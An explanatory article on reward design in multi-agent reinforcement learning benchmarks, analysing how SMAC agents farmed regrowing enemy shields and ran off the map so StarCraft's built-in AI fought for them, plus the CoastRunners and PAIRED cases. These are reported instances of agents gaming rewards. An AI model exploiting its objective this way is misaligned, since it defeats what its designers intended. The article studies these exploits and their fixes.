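# Dense rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks and the exploits they invite

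## Teams of learning agents and the rewards that train them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The environment is usually a game or a simulation, because learning can take millions of attempts. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as small StarCraft battles, football matches or kitchens where two cooks must divide the work. Every benchmark has to turn success into numerical rewards that agents can learn from. A point for a win often comes too rarely to teach an untrained agent anything, so designers also reward smaller achievements, such as damaging an enemy. Agents then sometimes collect these smaller rewards in ways that have little to do with winning.

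### Policies, episodes and returns

At each time step, an agent observes part of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which is usually a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete run, from the starting position to a win, a loss or the time limit. Learning means adjusting the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward.

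The sum of an episode's rewards is the return. Most methods count later rewards for less, by multiplying in a discount factor γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1, once for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward received 100 steps from now is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its immediate value. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, explains that discounting favours early rewards and keeps the total finite. Small repeated rewards can still add up to more than a large single one. A reward of 0.2 at every step forever totals 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, twice the value of a single immediate reward of 10.

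*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out the standard model of a team. Each agent has its own policy and sees only its own observations. All agents act at the same time, and their combined choice, the joint action, determines both the next state and a single reward that every member receives. This team reward makes the task cooperative in the formal sense. In a competitive task, such as chess, one side gains what the other loses. Mixed tasks combine the two. In a football match between two learning teams, for example, teammates share a reward that is opposed to the other team's.

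Designers can also reward each agent for its own actions. Some tasks combine these individual rewards with a team reward. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), for instance, uses a setting where each agent receives an immediate reward and the whole team receives a separate reward at the end of the episode.

### Why a reward for winning teaches slowly

Take a battle that random play wins once in 100,000 episodes, and pay 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. This is a sparse reward. A beginner plays more or less at random, so the chance that it has met any reward at all grows like this:

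| Episodes played | Chance of at least one win |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

If an episode lasts 100 steps, the first win takes ten million steps on average. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used set of small battles, reported results after ten million steps of training. On a task as hard as the imaginary one, a run of that length would contain one win on average, and more than a third of runs would contain none.

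Before the first win the agent learns nothing whatever, and a simple learning rule shows why. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward just received, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. If all the estimates start at zero and the reward is zero, the bracket is 0 + 0 − 0 and no estimate changes. The agent can play 99,999 losing episodes and finish with the same table it started with. The first win then changes only the entry for the last action. The value moves one step further back only when a later episode, won or lost, reaches the position in which the agent took that action. Methods that learn from whole episodes spread the value faster, but they also need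 a win first. Giving a reward of −1 for each loss hardly helps, because when every episode ends in a loss, they all get the same reward, however close the agent came to winning.

Rewards are harder to find by chance when agents must coordinate. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards* studies tasks that give no reward unless some minimum number of agents coordinate, so a team that falls just short of that number receives the same zero as a team that does nothing. If five agents must act correctly at the same moment, and each independently does so by chance one time in ten, all five will succeed together about once in 100,000 tries.

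The problem also arises in NetHack, a single-player dungeon game in which the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, notes that a program can easily detect this achievement, but it happens too rarely to give a usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the in-game score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending.

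A dense reward of this kind gives agents a reward at many or all steps. In the imaginary battle, the designers could reward every point of damage. If random play lands five hits in an average episode, 100,000 episodes produce half a million rewards, where the sparse scheme produced one. More usefully, the rewards differ from episode to episode. An attempt in which the agents happened to fire at the right moment scores higher than one in which they wandered off, so the learning rule can reinforce the better behavior from the start of training.

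Samvelyan and colleagues offer both a sparse and a dense reward in their benchmark. The sparse reward gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The dense reward, which is the default, counts damage dealt and received, with extra amounts for deaths on either side and for the result of the battle. Rewards added to the task's own reward in this way are called shaping rewards. They speed up learning, but they can also change which policy is optimal. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score assigned to states, avoids this problem under certain conditions.

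### What several agents add

A team reward does not show which agents earned it. Suppose four of five agents hit the enemy and the fifth runs into a corner. The team reward is positive, so a naive learning rule makes all five more likely to repeat what they did, including the run into the corner. This is the credit assignment problem, which *QLLM* (2025) describes as a central challenge of cooperative learning. A similar problem arises over time, since a win at step 100 may be due to a move at step 12.

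Individual rewards are awkward for agents whose useful work produces nothing to count. For example, a StarCraft Medivac heals its teammates and cannot attack, so it would receive nothing if each agent were rewarded for the damage it dealt.

Another approach is the difference reward, which gives each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. COMA, a learning method that Amato describes, estimates a similar quantity using a learned critic, a network that predicts the return of a joint action. Suppose agent A shoots while agent B stands behind a wall, and the critic predicts a return of 10. If A had not shot, the critic would have predicted 4. If A's policy shoots half the time, its average over the two choices is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and A gets credit for 10 − 7 = 3. If the prediction would have been 10 whatever B did, B's average is also 10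 and its credit is 0.

The idea has been influential, but according to Amato, few people still use COMA, because newer methods tend to outperform it. MAPPO, the most widely used method with a shared critic, leaves out the comparison for each agent. So in many current experiments, an idle agent still receives its share of the reward the others earn.

The agents also change one another's environment. Amato describes the simplest multi-agent method, in which each agent runs Q-learning by itself and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This is sound if the teammates' policies are fixed, but when they are learning too, the value of an action changes while the agent is trying to estimate it. For example, guarding a doorway loses its value once the teammate who was driving enemies through it learns to do something else. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It matters for reward design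 because a reward that encouraged sensible play against earlier opponents may encourage something quite different against current ones.

Several learners can also benefit together from a flaw. Under a team reward they don't need to coordinate, since any member that stumbles on a loophole raises everyone's reward. Agents with different jobs can benefit together too. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from PAIRED, a training method in which one learner, the adversary, sets tasks for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary and the antagonist both get more reward as the antagonist's score pulls ahead of the protagonist's. The designers hoped that this gap would steer the adversary towards tasks that are hard but possible.

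In a robotics version, the adversary could alter the forces on a robot in the middle of an episode. It pushed harder against the protagonist and made things easier for the antagonist. This widened the performance gap between them, which the adversary was rewarded for, but the training did not work. The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to visit different states, so that the state alone revealed which one was playing.

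### Exploits, mediocre habits and useful surprises

The reward is often only a proxy for the intended objective, which is what the designers want. A proxy is easier to measure or arrives sooner, and it usually goes up when the objective does. In Samvelyan and colleagues' battles, the stated goal is the highest possible win rate, while the default reward is largely for damage dealt. The two usually agree because a team that deals more damage generally wins more often.

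The best-known case of an agent scoring well on a proxy without meeting the objective is CoastRunners, a single-agent boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent circled a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more points than human players without having to finish the race.

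That is a reward exploit, which is behaviour that earns high reward within the rules of the environment but fails the intended objective. The StarCraft agents also exploit their reward when they let enemy shields grow back in order to shoot them down again. Much of the literature uses the terms "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", often with a wider meaning.

In an environment exploit, an agent earns reward through a bug or a missing constraint in the simulator. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A reward for moving forward may be fine, but the simulator allowed a kind of movement that its designers had not thought about.

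A third kind of failure, the local optimum, is often mistaken for an exploit. The learner keeps a mediocre habit because every small change makes its results worse, although a large change would improve them. Samvelyan and colleagues describe an example on a map called "corridor", where six allied units face 24 fast attackers and need to retreat to a narrow passage before they fight. The agents stayed where they were and collected rewards for damage until the enemy surrounded them. Samvelyan and colleagues blame the lack of any directed exploration in the methods they tested, although the behaviour looks like the pursuit of damage rewards at the expense of winning. Their results support this explanation. With QMIX, the strongest method they tried, the median of twelve runs won no battles on this map, but the best run won 75 per cent. Winning was therefore learnable on the benchmark, but most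 runs never found the way to do it.

Finally, a strategy can be unexpected and still serve the objective. In Move 37 of a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, although by convention such a move was played only on the third or fourth. Commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The move isn't considered an exploit because the objective in Go is to win, and it helped AlphaGo do so legally.

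| Behaviour | Return | Intended objective | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward exploit | High | Missed | Change the reward |
| Environment exploit | High | Missed, or met only in letter | Repair the simulator or add a rule |
| Local optimum | Lower than the reward allows | Missed or poorly met | Explore more, train longer or change the method |
| Useful surprise | High | Served | None needed |

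The table's rows overlap somewhat. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between reward exploits and environment exploits is "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment together define the task. They classify one StarCraft case by how it was fixed. It counts as an environment exploit because the designers changed the simulator, but it would have counted as a reward exploit if they had added a penalty to the reward instead. This convention is workable for a catalogue, but it means the same behaviour can change category depending on which fix the programmer chooses.

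Reward exploits and local optima can also be hard to tell apart. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters instead of going deeper. Dharna and colleagues present this as successful optimisation of a poor proxy. But descending also earns points, so if a skilled player could have scored higher by descending, the agents had also settled into a local optimum of the score.

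Training a stronger learner helps to distinguish a local optimum from a reward exploit. The stronger learner should escape a local optimum, but it may exploit the reward more, because Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

They also observe that a loophole is not a bad thing for someone who only wants to develop better learning algorithms, because the agent has shown that it can maximise the reward it was given. This defence works less well for a benchmark that trains agents on one quantity and ranks methods by another. If agents train on damage but methods are ranked by win rate, the method that is best at maximising its reward may be the one that finds the exploit, and it will then rank among the worst.

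## StarCraft battles: a reward for damage and enemy shields that grow back

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 22 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In a normal game, players gather resources and construct buildings before they fight. SMAC keeps only the close control of individual soldiers, which players call micromanagement. Agents in SMAC let enemy shields regrow so that they could shoot them down again. The reward is simple enough that one can calculate when this trick should increase their total reward.

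### One agent per unit and a scripted enemy

Samvelyan and colleagues gave every allied soldier its own agent. On a map 32 units across, an agent sees 9 units in every direction and can shoot targets up to 6 units away. It observes the position, health, shield and type of each soldier in view, but it cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. At each step it can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within range. The enemy army follows the game's built-in handwritten rules and attacks as soon as the episode starts. The battle ends when one side has no soldiers left or when time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat.

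In ordinary StarCraft, an idle unit shoots back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for allied units in SMAC because they wanted agents to discover tactics by themselves. An allied unit therefore fires only when its agent selects an attack action. This matters for the shield exploit because a team can hold its fire in the middle of a battle for as long as it survives.

The agents train on reward, but researchers judge them by win rate. In the original experiments, training paused every 20,000 steps for 24 test battles without exploratory actions, and the test win rate was the share of those battles the team won. Samvelyan and colleagues ran each method 12 times on each map. They recommend reporting the median so that one outlier run does not distort the result.

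### What the default reward pays for

The version of the dense reward in the published experiments has only three terms, all of them positive:

| Event | Points before scaling |
| --- | --- |
| Enemy loses one point of health or shield | 1 |
| Enemy unit dies | 10 |
| Team wins the battle | 200 |
| Allied unit takes damage or dies | 0 |

The software also has settings that subtract points when allied units take damage or die, but the published experiments did not use them. A team could therefore lose five of its six soldiers and still receive the full reward if the sixth killed the remaining enemies.

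SMAC then scales the rewards so that the most a team can normally earn in a battle is about 20. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which presents a version of the benchmark that runs without StarCraft II, explains that each reward is divided by the sum of all the enemies' health and shields and all the possible bonuses, then multiplied by 20. In an imaginary battle against a single enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points, and with bonuses of 10 and 200, the sum is 100 + 50 + 10 + 200 = 360, so each point of damage is worth 20/360, or about 0.056.

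On crowded maps, the 10-point kill bonuses can add up to more than the 200-point victory bonus. On corridor, where the enemy has 24 units, they total 240 points. A team that kills 20 of the 24 attackers and then dies has earned 200 points in kill bonuses, as much as the victory bonus it missed. This helps learning, since a near miss scores much better than a rout, but it also makes a high return a poor guide to whether the team won.

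Samvelyan and colleagues let users adjust the reward through the software's settings, but not the maps, the time limits or the enemy's difficulty. However, they "strongly discourage disingenuous engineering of the reward function", such as tuning a different reward for each map. A designer who knew that the corridor map calls for a retreat to a narrow passage could reward agents for standing in the passage, and the benchmark would then measure the designer's knowledge of the map. But the warning also discourages repairing the reward only on the maps where a flaw shows up, so a repair has to suit all 22.

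### The report of agents farming shields

Units of the Protoss, one of the three races in StarCraft, have shields as well as health. An attacker has to bring a unit's shield down to zero before it can damage the unit's health. If the unit goes for a while without taking damage, its shield grows back, but lost health does not.

Dharna and colleagues print a short statement from Mikayel Samvelyan, the SMAC paper's first author, who recalls that the agents learned to exploit the shields' regrowth. When they could have killed a Protoss unit, they instead let its shields recover and shot them down again, repeatedly. He writes that this earned more reward but was obviously not a good way to fight. Video game players call this farming, which means repeatedly collecting the same reward from a source that renews itself.

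The statement is a recollection published seven years after the benchmark came out. Samvelyan doesn't name the map or the learning method, and he gives no learning curve, win rate or count of cycles, so we can't tell how common the behaviour was across runs. In the 2019 paper, Samvelyan and colleagues mention that Protoss shields regrow and describe a good deal of learned behaviour, such as Marines forming a line before they open fire and falling back when badly hurt, but they don't mention farming.

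Still, the account deserves some weight, because Samvelyan helped build the benchmark, is reporting on his own agents, and is telling a story that doesn't make his design look good. Two later groups have also described the reward in enough detail to show that agents could exploit it, whether or not his did.

### One cycle under three rules

Return to the imaginary enemy with 50 shield points and 100 health points. The team has shot away the shield. It now waits for the shield to regrow and shoots it away again. What this cycle earns depends entirely on how the reward treats the regrowth:

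| Rule | Shield regrows by 50 | Team shoots it down again | Whole cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage only: recovery counts for nothing | 0 | +50 | +50 |
| Signed change: recovery counts against the team | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Absolute value: any change counts in the team's favour | +50 | +50 | +100 |

Rewarding only damage is the obvious choice, and it matches the reward Samvelyan describes in his statement. It is harmless against Marines, which have no shields and do not heal by themselves. Protoss shields grow back, however, so agents can get reward for damaging the same shield repeatedly.

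With signed changes, the team pays for the regrowth and merely earns its money back by shooting. Discounting makes the cycle slightly worse than nothing, because the loss comes before the gain. (Signed changes are close relatives of potential-based shaping, for which a general theorem rules out profitable cycles.)

When the reward uses the absolute value of the change in an enemy's shield, agents earn reward both when the shield falls and when it recovers. *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how teams of agents explore, describes SMAC's default reward as working this way.

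### When waiting pays

A cycle that earns 50 points is not necessarily worth waiting for. Suppose the imaginary enemy is the last one left, its shield is gone, and the team can kill it immediately. The kill removes 100 health points and brings the bonuses of 10 and 200, so finishing now is worth V = 310.

Alternatively, the team can hold its fire for T steps while D = 50 shield points grow back, then shoot them down and kill the enemy. Under the damage-only rule, that earns 360 points instead of 310, but T steps later, so from where the team stands it is worth γᵀ × 360. Waiting pays when

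γᵀ (D + V) > V

and taking logarithms gives the longest wait that is worth it:

T < ln(1 + D/V) / ln(1/γ)

Samvelyan and colleagues used γ = 0.99. With V = 310 the limit comes out at 14.9 steps, and with V = 100 it is 40.3. The scaling to 20 makes no difference, because it multiplies D and V by the same number. The discount factor makes a very large difference:

| Value of finishing now (V) | Longest wait that pays, γ = 0.99 | Longest wait that pays, γ = 0.999 |
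| --- | --- | --- |
| 310 | 14 steps | 149 steps |
| 100 | 40 steps | 405 steps |
| 50 | 68 steps | 692 steps |

Raising the discount factor so that agents give more weight to a distant victory also makes them more prone to farming reward by waiting for enemy shields to grow back.

If one cycle is worthwhile, so is the next, because the team finishes each cycle in the position where it started. The best policy is then to keep farming until just before time runs out, then kill the enemy and win. A team that managed this in every battle would still have a perfect win rate. But Samvelyan and colleagues list no clock among the agents' observations. Their agents do have a memory and could perhaps learn to count, but a team that misjudges the time limit loses the battle, which is the most likely way for farming to lower the win rate.

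Samvelyan and colleagues give neither the delay before shields regrow nor the speed of regrowth. StarCraft II players commonly quote a delay of about ten seconds and then two points per second, at the game's normal speed, and those figures are good enough for a rough check. Michalski and colleagues, who set out to copy SMAC's default behaviour, treat one agent step as eight game steps of a sixteenth of a second each, or half a second, so 14 agent steps last 7 seconds and 40 last 20 seconds.

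On those figures nothing grows back for the first 20 steps, and the full 50 points need another 50 steps, so T = 70. The team would be giving up 310 points now for 0.99⁷⁰ × 360, which is about 178. Shooting at a half-grown shield doesn't help, because the 20-step delay alone reduces V by 18 per cent. For V = 310 that is 56 points, more than the whole shield is worth. Even with V = 100, waiting lowers the return. A 70-step cycle breaks even only when finishing is worth about 49 points or less.

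This suggests that a team that has all but beaten its enemy has no reason to farm shield damage. The exploit works only when V is small, most obviously because the team expects to lose. If an attempt to finish the enemy earns 310 points when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, a chance of success of about one in six lowers V to 49.

During learning, the agents act on their estimate of V, which can be much lower than the true value. Until they have won a battle, their estimates do not include the 200-point bonus, and shooting at shields may look like the best option.

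Farming takes some skill, however. The enemy keeps attacking while its shields recover, so the agents have to stay alive for 35 seconds without firing a shot. Farming is most likely on maps where Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face Zealots, which have to get close to strike. The right tactic there is kiting, in which the Stalkers retreat just fast enough to make the Zealots chase them, then turn to shoot when it is safe. A team that has learned to retreat but not yet to kill is therefore more likely to discover that shields grow back.

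Facing several enemies at once changes the calculation less than one might expect. With five enemies, the team can shoot at one while the others recover, and if the recoveries are evenly spread, a full shield comes back every 14 steps. But finishing the battle with all five still alive also earns more, 5 × 110 + 200 = 750 points if one ignores the time it takes to kill them. For D = 50 and V = 750, the longest worthwhile wait is 6 steps, which is shorter than the 14 steps between full shields.

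Samvelyan writes that farming maximised the agents' reward. It does maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards, which grows by 50 with every cycle. It maximises the discounted return with γ = 0.99 only if the shields grew back much faster than players say, or if the team had little chance of winning. Early experiments may also have used a different discount factor. It is unclear from his account which of these explanations is right.

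### The absolute value in SMAC's code

Gupta and colleagues describe SMAC's default reward in an appendix. At every step, SMAC adds up the health and shield points that all enemies have lost since the previous step, adds the bonus for any kills, and takes the absolute value of the result. They explain that the absolute value keeps the reward positive, because the sum can be negative when shields grow back. But it also rewards agents when their enemies recover.

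SMAC takes the absolute value of the total change across enemies, not of each enemy's change. Suppose that in one step the team does 30 points of damage to one Zealot while other Zealots regain 10. The reward is |30 − 10| = 20, so the regrowth lowers the reward by 10, much as it would under signed changes. Now suppose that only one agent is shooting, and it does 5 points of damage while the other Zealots regain 10. The reward is |5 − 10| = 5. If that agent had held its fire, the reward would have been 10. The rule therefore most rewards a team whose agents all stop and resume shooting at the same time.

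It also makes waiting pay more often. On the players' figures, one shield point returns at every step from the 21st to the 70th, and after discounting these 50 points are worth about 32 at the start of the wait. The condition becomes

32 + 0.495 (50 + V) > V

which holds for V up to about 112, compared with 49 when only damage counts. This is still well short of 310, so a team that can win at once should do so, but the range of battles in which farming pays has more than doubled.

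Enemy health can also recover on the maps MMM and MMM2, where the enemy army includes a Medivac that heals other units. The formula treats shields and health alike, so agents should also earn a reward whenever the Medivac heals more damage than they inflict. Gupta and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their description.

Gupta and colleagues tested how the formula affects learning. SMAC has a setting that replaces the absolute value with signed changes and also subtracts points when allied units are damaged or killed. A weight p scales this penalty, so that allied losses count as much as enemy losses at p = 1 and are ignored at p = 0. With p = 0, the only difference from the default is the absolute value, so comparing the two isolates its effect. The researchers trained two methods, VDN and QMIX, with the default reward and with signed changes at p = 0 and p = 0.5.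 Both methods estimate a value for each agent's actions and combine these into a team value, VDN by addition and QMIX with a further network.

On most maps the choice of reward made little difference. On some, the signed versions did better than the default, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the absolute value had hurt performance by rewarding agents for letting enemies recover. This remains a hypothesis, because their graphs compare the methods' performance, with six runs each, and a higher win rate could have other causes. Counting the shield points that enemies regain in each episode, with and without the absolute value, would test the idea directly.

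Why would anyone insist on a positive reward in the first place? Gupta and colleagues argue that SMAC's designers had QMIX in mind and deliberately left out any punishment for losing allied units, because such punishments can stop a team from learning to cooperate. They illustrate the problem with two hunters who earn 1 point if they both grab their prey at the same moment and lose p points if only one of them tries. (This p is a separate penalty from the weight in SMAC.) Early in training, each hunter picks at random among three actions and so tries to grab one time in three. From the point of view of either hunter:

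- grabbing earns on average 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × p
- not grabbing earns on average −1/3 × p, since the partner sometimes grabs alone

Once p is greater than 1, grabbing the prey looks worse than leaving it alone, so both hunters learn not to grab it, even though catching it together would be best. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Similarly, a soldier in a battle can learn to hang back because advancing without support usually gets it killed.

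In SMAC, VDN and QMIX won almost every battle at p = 0.5 on the maps that Gupta and colleagues show, but at p = 1 both failed on many maps, including 8m, a battle between two groups of eight Marines. QMIX had reached a median win rate of 100 per cent on 8m in the original experiments.

There was a good reason to leave out heavy penalties for allied losses, but it does not justify taking the absolute value. Using signed changes with p = 0 adds no penalty for allied losses, and it performed about as well as the default on most maps. The only negative rewards left are those for enemy recovery, which cancel the gain from farming. Replacing negative totals with zero would be a weaker repair. It would stop rewarding the regrowth itself, but a team that held its fire while the shield regrew and then shot it down would still gain 50 points per cycle.

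### What the patch left in place

Dharna and colleagues write that the shield exploit was "patched" but don't explain how. The introduction to *SMAC*, the software that the Oxford research group WhiRL distributes, covers installation, maps and replays but not the terms of the reward. The best evidence about the code is therefore an appendix that Gupta and colleagues wrote two years after the benchmark's release, in which they describe a default reward that still increased when enemy shields grew back. The patch may have addressed one form of the behaviour during development, and the absolute value may even have been part of the patch. Either way, the incentive was still there in 2021, along with a setting that removes it.

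A second sign appears in Michalski and colleagues' 2023 description of SMAC, where they note that returns should lie between 0 and 20 but can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. They describe the reward as the points removed from enemies at each step and, unlike the first account, do not mention an absolute value. Under either account, a team can earn reward for the same shield points more than once.

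In the imaginary battle against one enemy, a clean win brings a return of exactly 20 before discounting. Each farming cycle adds 2.8 when only damage counts. A team that shoots down the shield, repeats the cycle seven times and never kills the enemy loses the battle but ends with 400 points, or a return of 22, which is more than a clean win brings. With the absolute value, four cycles are enough to exceed the return from a clean win.

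For this reason, returns are an unreliable basis for comparisons on maps with shields. Michalski and colleagues use them to show that learning methods perform similarly in SMAClite and SMAC, although they also examined the agents' tactics and moved trained agents from one environment to the other. Looking at returns and win rates together is more informative. A return above 20 is harmless if the win rate is high, since shields can also recover while a team chases an enemy it is trying to kill. If the team rarely wins, it is probably letting shields grow back so that it can damage them again for more reward.

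The learning curves in the 2019 paper show only win rates, so they cannot settle how common farming was. They do put some limits on the damage. Eight of the 22 maps have Protoss enemies, and these are the final results of QMIX on them, with the default reward:

| Map | Enemy units | Median win rate | Best of 12 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2m_vs_1z | 1 Zealot | 100% | 100% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 Zealots | 100% | 100% |
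| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 100% | 100% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 4 Zealots | 95% | 100% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 5 Zealots | 31% | 70% |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 16% | 79% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 8 Zealots | 0% | 4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0% | 0% |

QMIX won nearly every battle on four of the maps, so any remaining incentive to farm did not stop it from winning. This fits the calculation, in which a team that can win has little reason to wait.

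The results on the map 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers face five Zealots, give more reason to suspect farming. Samvelyan and colleagues noticed that the agents sometimes kited better than on the easier map with four Zealots, yet won much less often. They suggest that the longer episodes made it harder to tell which actions had led to a win. Farming would look similar, with long chases, capable retreats and few kills, and the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

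Anyone repeating the experiment needs to be careful about the version of StarCraft II. WhiRL warns that performance is not always comparable between versions, and that the 2019 paper's results come from version 4.6.2, not the later 4.10. A change to a unit's shield or weapons would change D, V and T, so the exploit could appear or disappear even if the reward stayed the same.

### Corridor, where the reward was not the problem

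On the corridor map, the agents also settled for doing damage. The allied Zealots fought in the open instead of falling back to the narrow passage. But their 24 opponents are Zerglings, which have no shields, so the team can't collect the same 50 points repeatedly. To get a really high return, it has to kill all 24 and take the victory bonus. Fighting in the open therefore gave the agents a lower return than they could have achieved, which makes it a local optimum rather than an exploit. The better strategy was hard to find because a single Zealot that walks to the passage while its teammates fight in the open does less damage and helps nobody. Falling back raises the return only when the others come too.

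The spread of results supports this reading. The best QMIX run won 75 per cent of its battles, but the mean over the 12 runs was 8 per cent, so that one run accounted for roughly three quarters of all QMIX's wins. The best run of IQL, in which each agent learns independently, won 8 per cent of its battles, and COMA won none in any run.

Researchers later reported that more efficient exploration greatly improved results on the hardest maps, including corridor. By 2022, when *SMACv2* introduced a successor to the benchmark, methods had reached near-perfect win rates on most of the original maps, and even agents that learned independently performed strongly. *SMACv2* concludes that the original SMAC may have become so easy that it no longer distinguishes good methods from better ones.

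The shield exploit may be an exception to the rule that stronger learners are better at exploiting a flawed reward. A stronger team is more likely to win, which raises V, and when V is high, waiting for shields to grow back isn't worth the delay at γ = 0.99. The agents most likely to farm shields would then be mediocre ones that can survive a battle but can't yet finish it.

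## StarCraft battles when only winning is rewarded

One way to stop agents from farming a reward for damage is to remove that reward. SMAC's sparse option does this by giving +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or a timeout, and nothing in between. Agents then gain nothing from damaging an enemy's shield again after it regrows. The sparse reward also matches the win rate, which Samvelyan and colleagues use to judge agents. But agents trained without the damage reward still found a way to win without learning to fight.

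### Agents that ran off the battlefield

Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the SMAC paper, describes the first experiments without shaping in a statement that Dharna and colleagues print. The reward went up during training, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to beat the enemy. When they looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the agents had learned to run out of what Foerster calls the simulator's "field of control", where their units no longer obeyed them. Control went back to StarCraft II's built-in AI, the handwritten program that also commands the enemy in SMAC. Foerster calls this AI "pretty competent", and it fought the battles in the agents' place.

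The wins were real, so the win rate rose with the reward. Comparing the two, which can expose shield farming, would not have revealed the problem. The researchers noticed it only by looking at the agents' behaviour. SMAC can save replays of battles, which makes this check fairly easy.

Agents would find the exit before they learned to fight because the learning rule reinforces whatever came before a win, and random play would win more often by leaving. In the imaginary battle, random play wins by fighting once in 100,000 episodes. Suppose that random movement carries the team over the boundary once in 100 episodes, and that the built-in AI then wins half the time. The team would then win by leaving once in 200 episodes, or 500 times for every win by fighting. Leaving is also easy to repeat, since each agent only has to keep moving in one direction, while a proper attack requires several agents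 to shoot at the same target.

Discounting may have pushed the agents the same way. Every defeat costs 1 point, but a later defeat costs less once discounted. With γ = 0.99, a team that fights and loses at step 30 has a return of −0.99³⁰, or −0.74. If it runs away and survives until a time limit at step 120, its return is −0.99¹²⁰, or −0.30. Suppose a fight lasts 30 steps and the team wins with probability w. Fighting is better than running away only when

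0.74 (2w − 1) > −0.30

which means that w has to be above about 0.30. A beginner that would win one battle in ten gets a higher return by running away, and if it runs far enough it crosses the boundary. Foerster doesn't mention discounting, so this is only a plausible route to the exploit. Paying 0 for a defeat instead of −1 would remove the incentive to run.

Foerster's claim that leaving maximised the reward can't be literally true on every map. Where both sides have the same soldiers, the built-in AI is fighting itself and should win about half the time, for an average reward of 0. A skilled team wins nearly every battle on the easier maps of this kind, for an average close to 1. Leaving was therefore partly a local optimum. A team that tried to fight instead would at first lose almost every battle, and its average reward would fall back towards −1.

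Dharna and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the environment's boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. They don't explain whether units now stop at the edge or stay under the agents' control beyond it, but either rule would prevent the exploit. A penalty for leaving would have needed tuning. With equal armies, leaving raises a beginner's average reward from −1 to 0, so it would still be worthwhile under any penalty smaller than 1.

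Two other rules in SMAC keep the game's software from controlling units in place of the agents. One is the ban on automatic return fire, and the other limits attack orders to enemies within shooting range. Without that limit, StarCraft's own attack command would make a unit walk to a distant target and start fighting without further orders. Samvelyan and colleagues say the limit is meant to keep each agent's decisions local. They don't connect either rule with the boundary exploit, so it is unclear whether the exploit influenced the design.

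It is also unclear which StarCraft exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched the shield exploit. Foerster places his story in "the first experiments" without reward shaping. If he means the first experiments of all, the designers may have added the damage reward after the sparse one failed. He could also mean the first in a later series that left shaping out, in which case the designers removed a reward that agents were exploiting and then ran into a different exploit. Foerster's statement doesn't establish this second order of events.

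### What a reward for winning does prevent

A sparse reward might seem harder to exploit than a dense one because agents have only one reward to manipulate, for winning, instead of thousands of small rewards for damage.

In the boundary case, agents rewarded only for winning exploited the environment, so a reward that contains nothing but the intended objective can still leave something to exploit. Dharna and colleagues conclude more generally that optimisation can use any degree of freedom in the environment, whether or not the designers thought of it as part of the task. They give a similar example from electronics, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that produced a steady signal but instead built a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

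A weaker version of the claim survives. SMAC's sparse reward pays at most once per episode and never more than 1, so agents can't increase their return by repeating anything. That rules out shield farming and every other cycle. But the sparse reward also creates an incentive of its own, to postpone defeat:

| Behaviour | Default damage reward | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letting shields regrow and shooting them down again | Can pay if a win is unlikely | Never pays |
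| Leaving the battle to the built-in AI | Pays for the damage it does and for a win | Pays for a win |
| Running away to delay defeat | Pays nothing if enemies have no shields | Pays, because of discounting |

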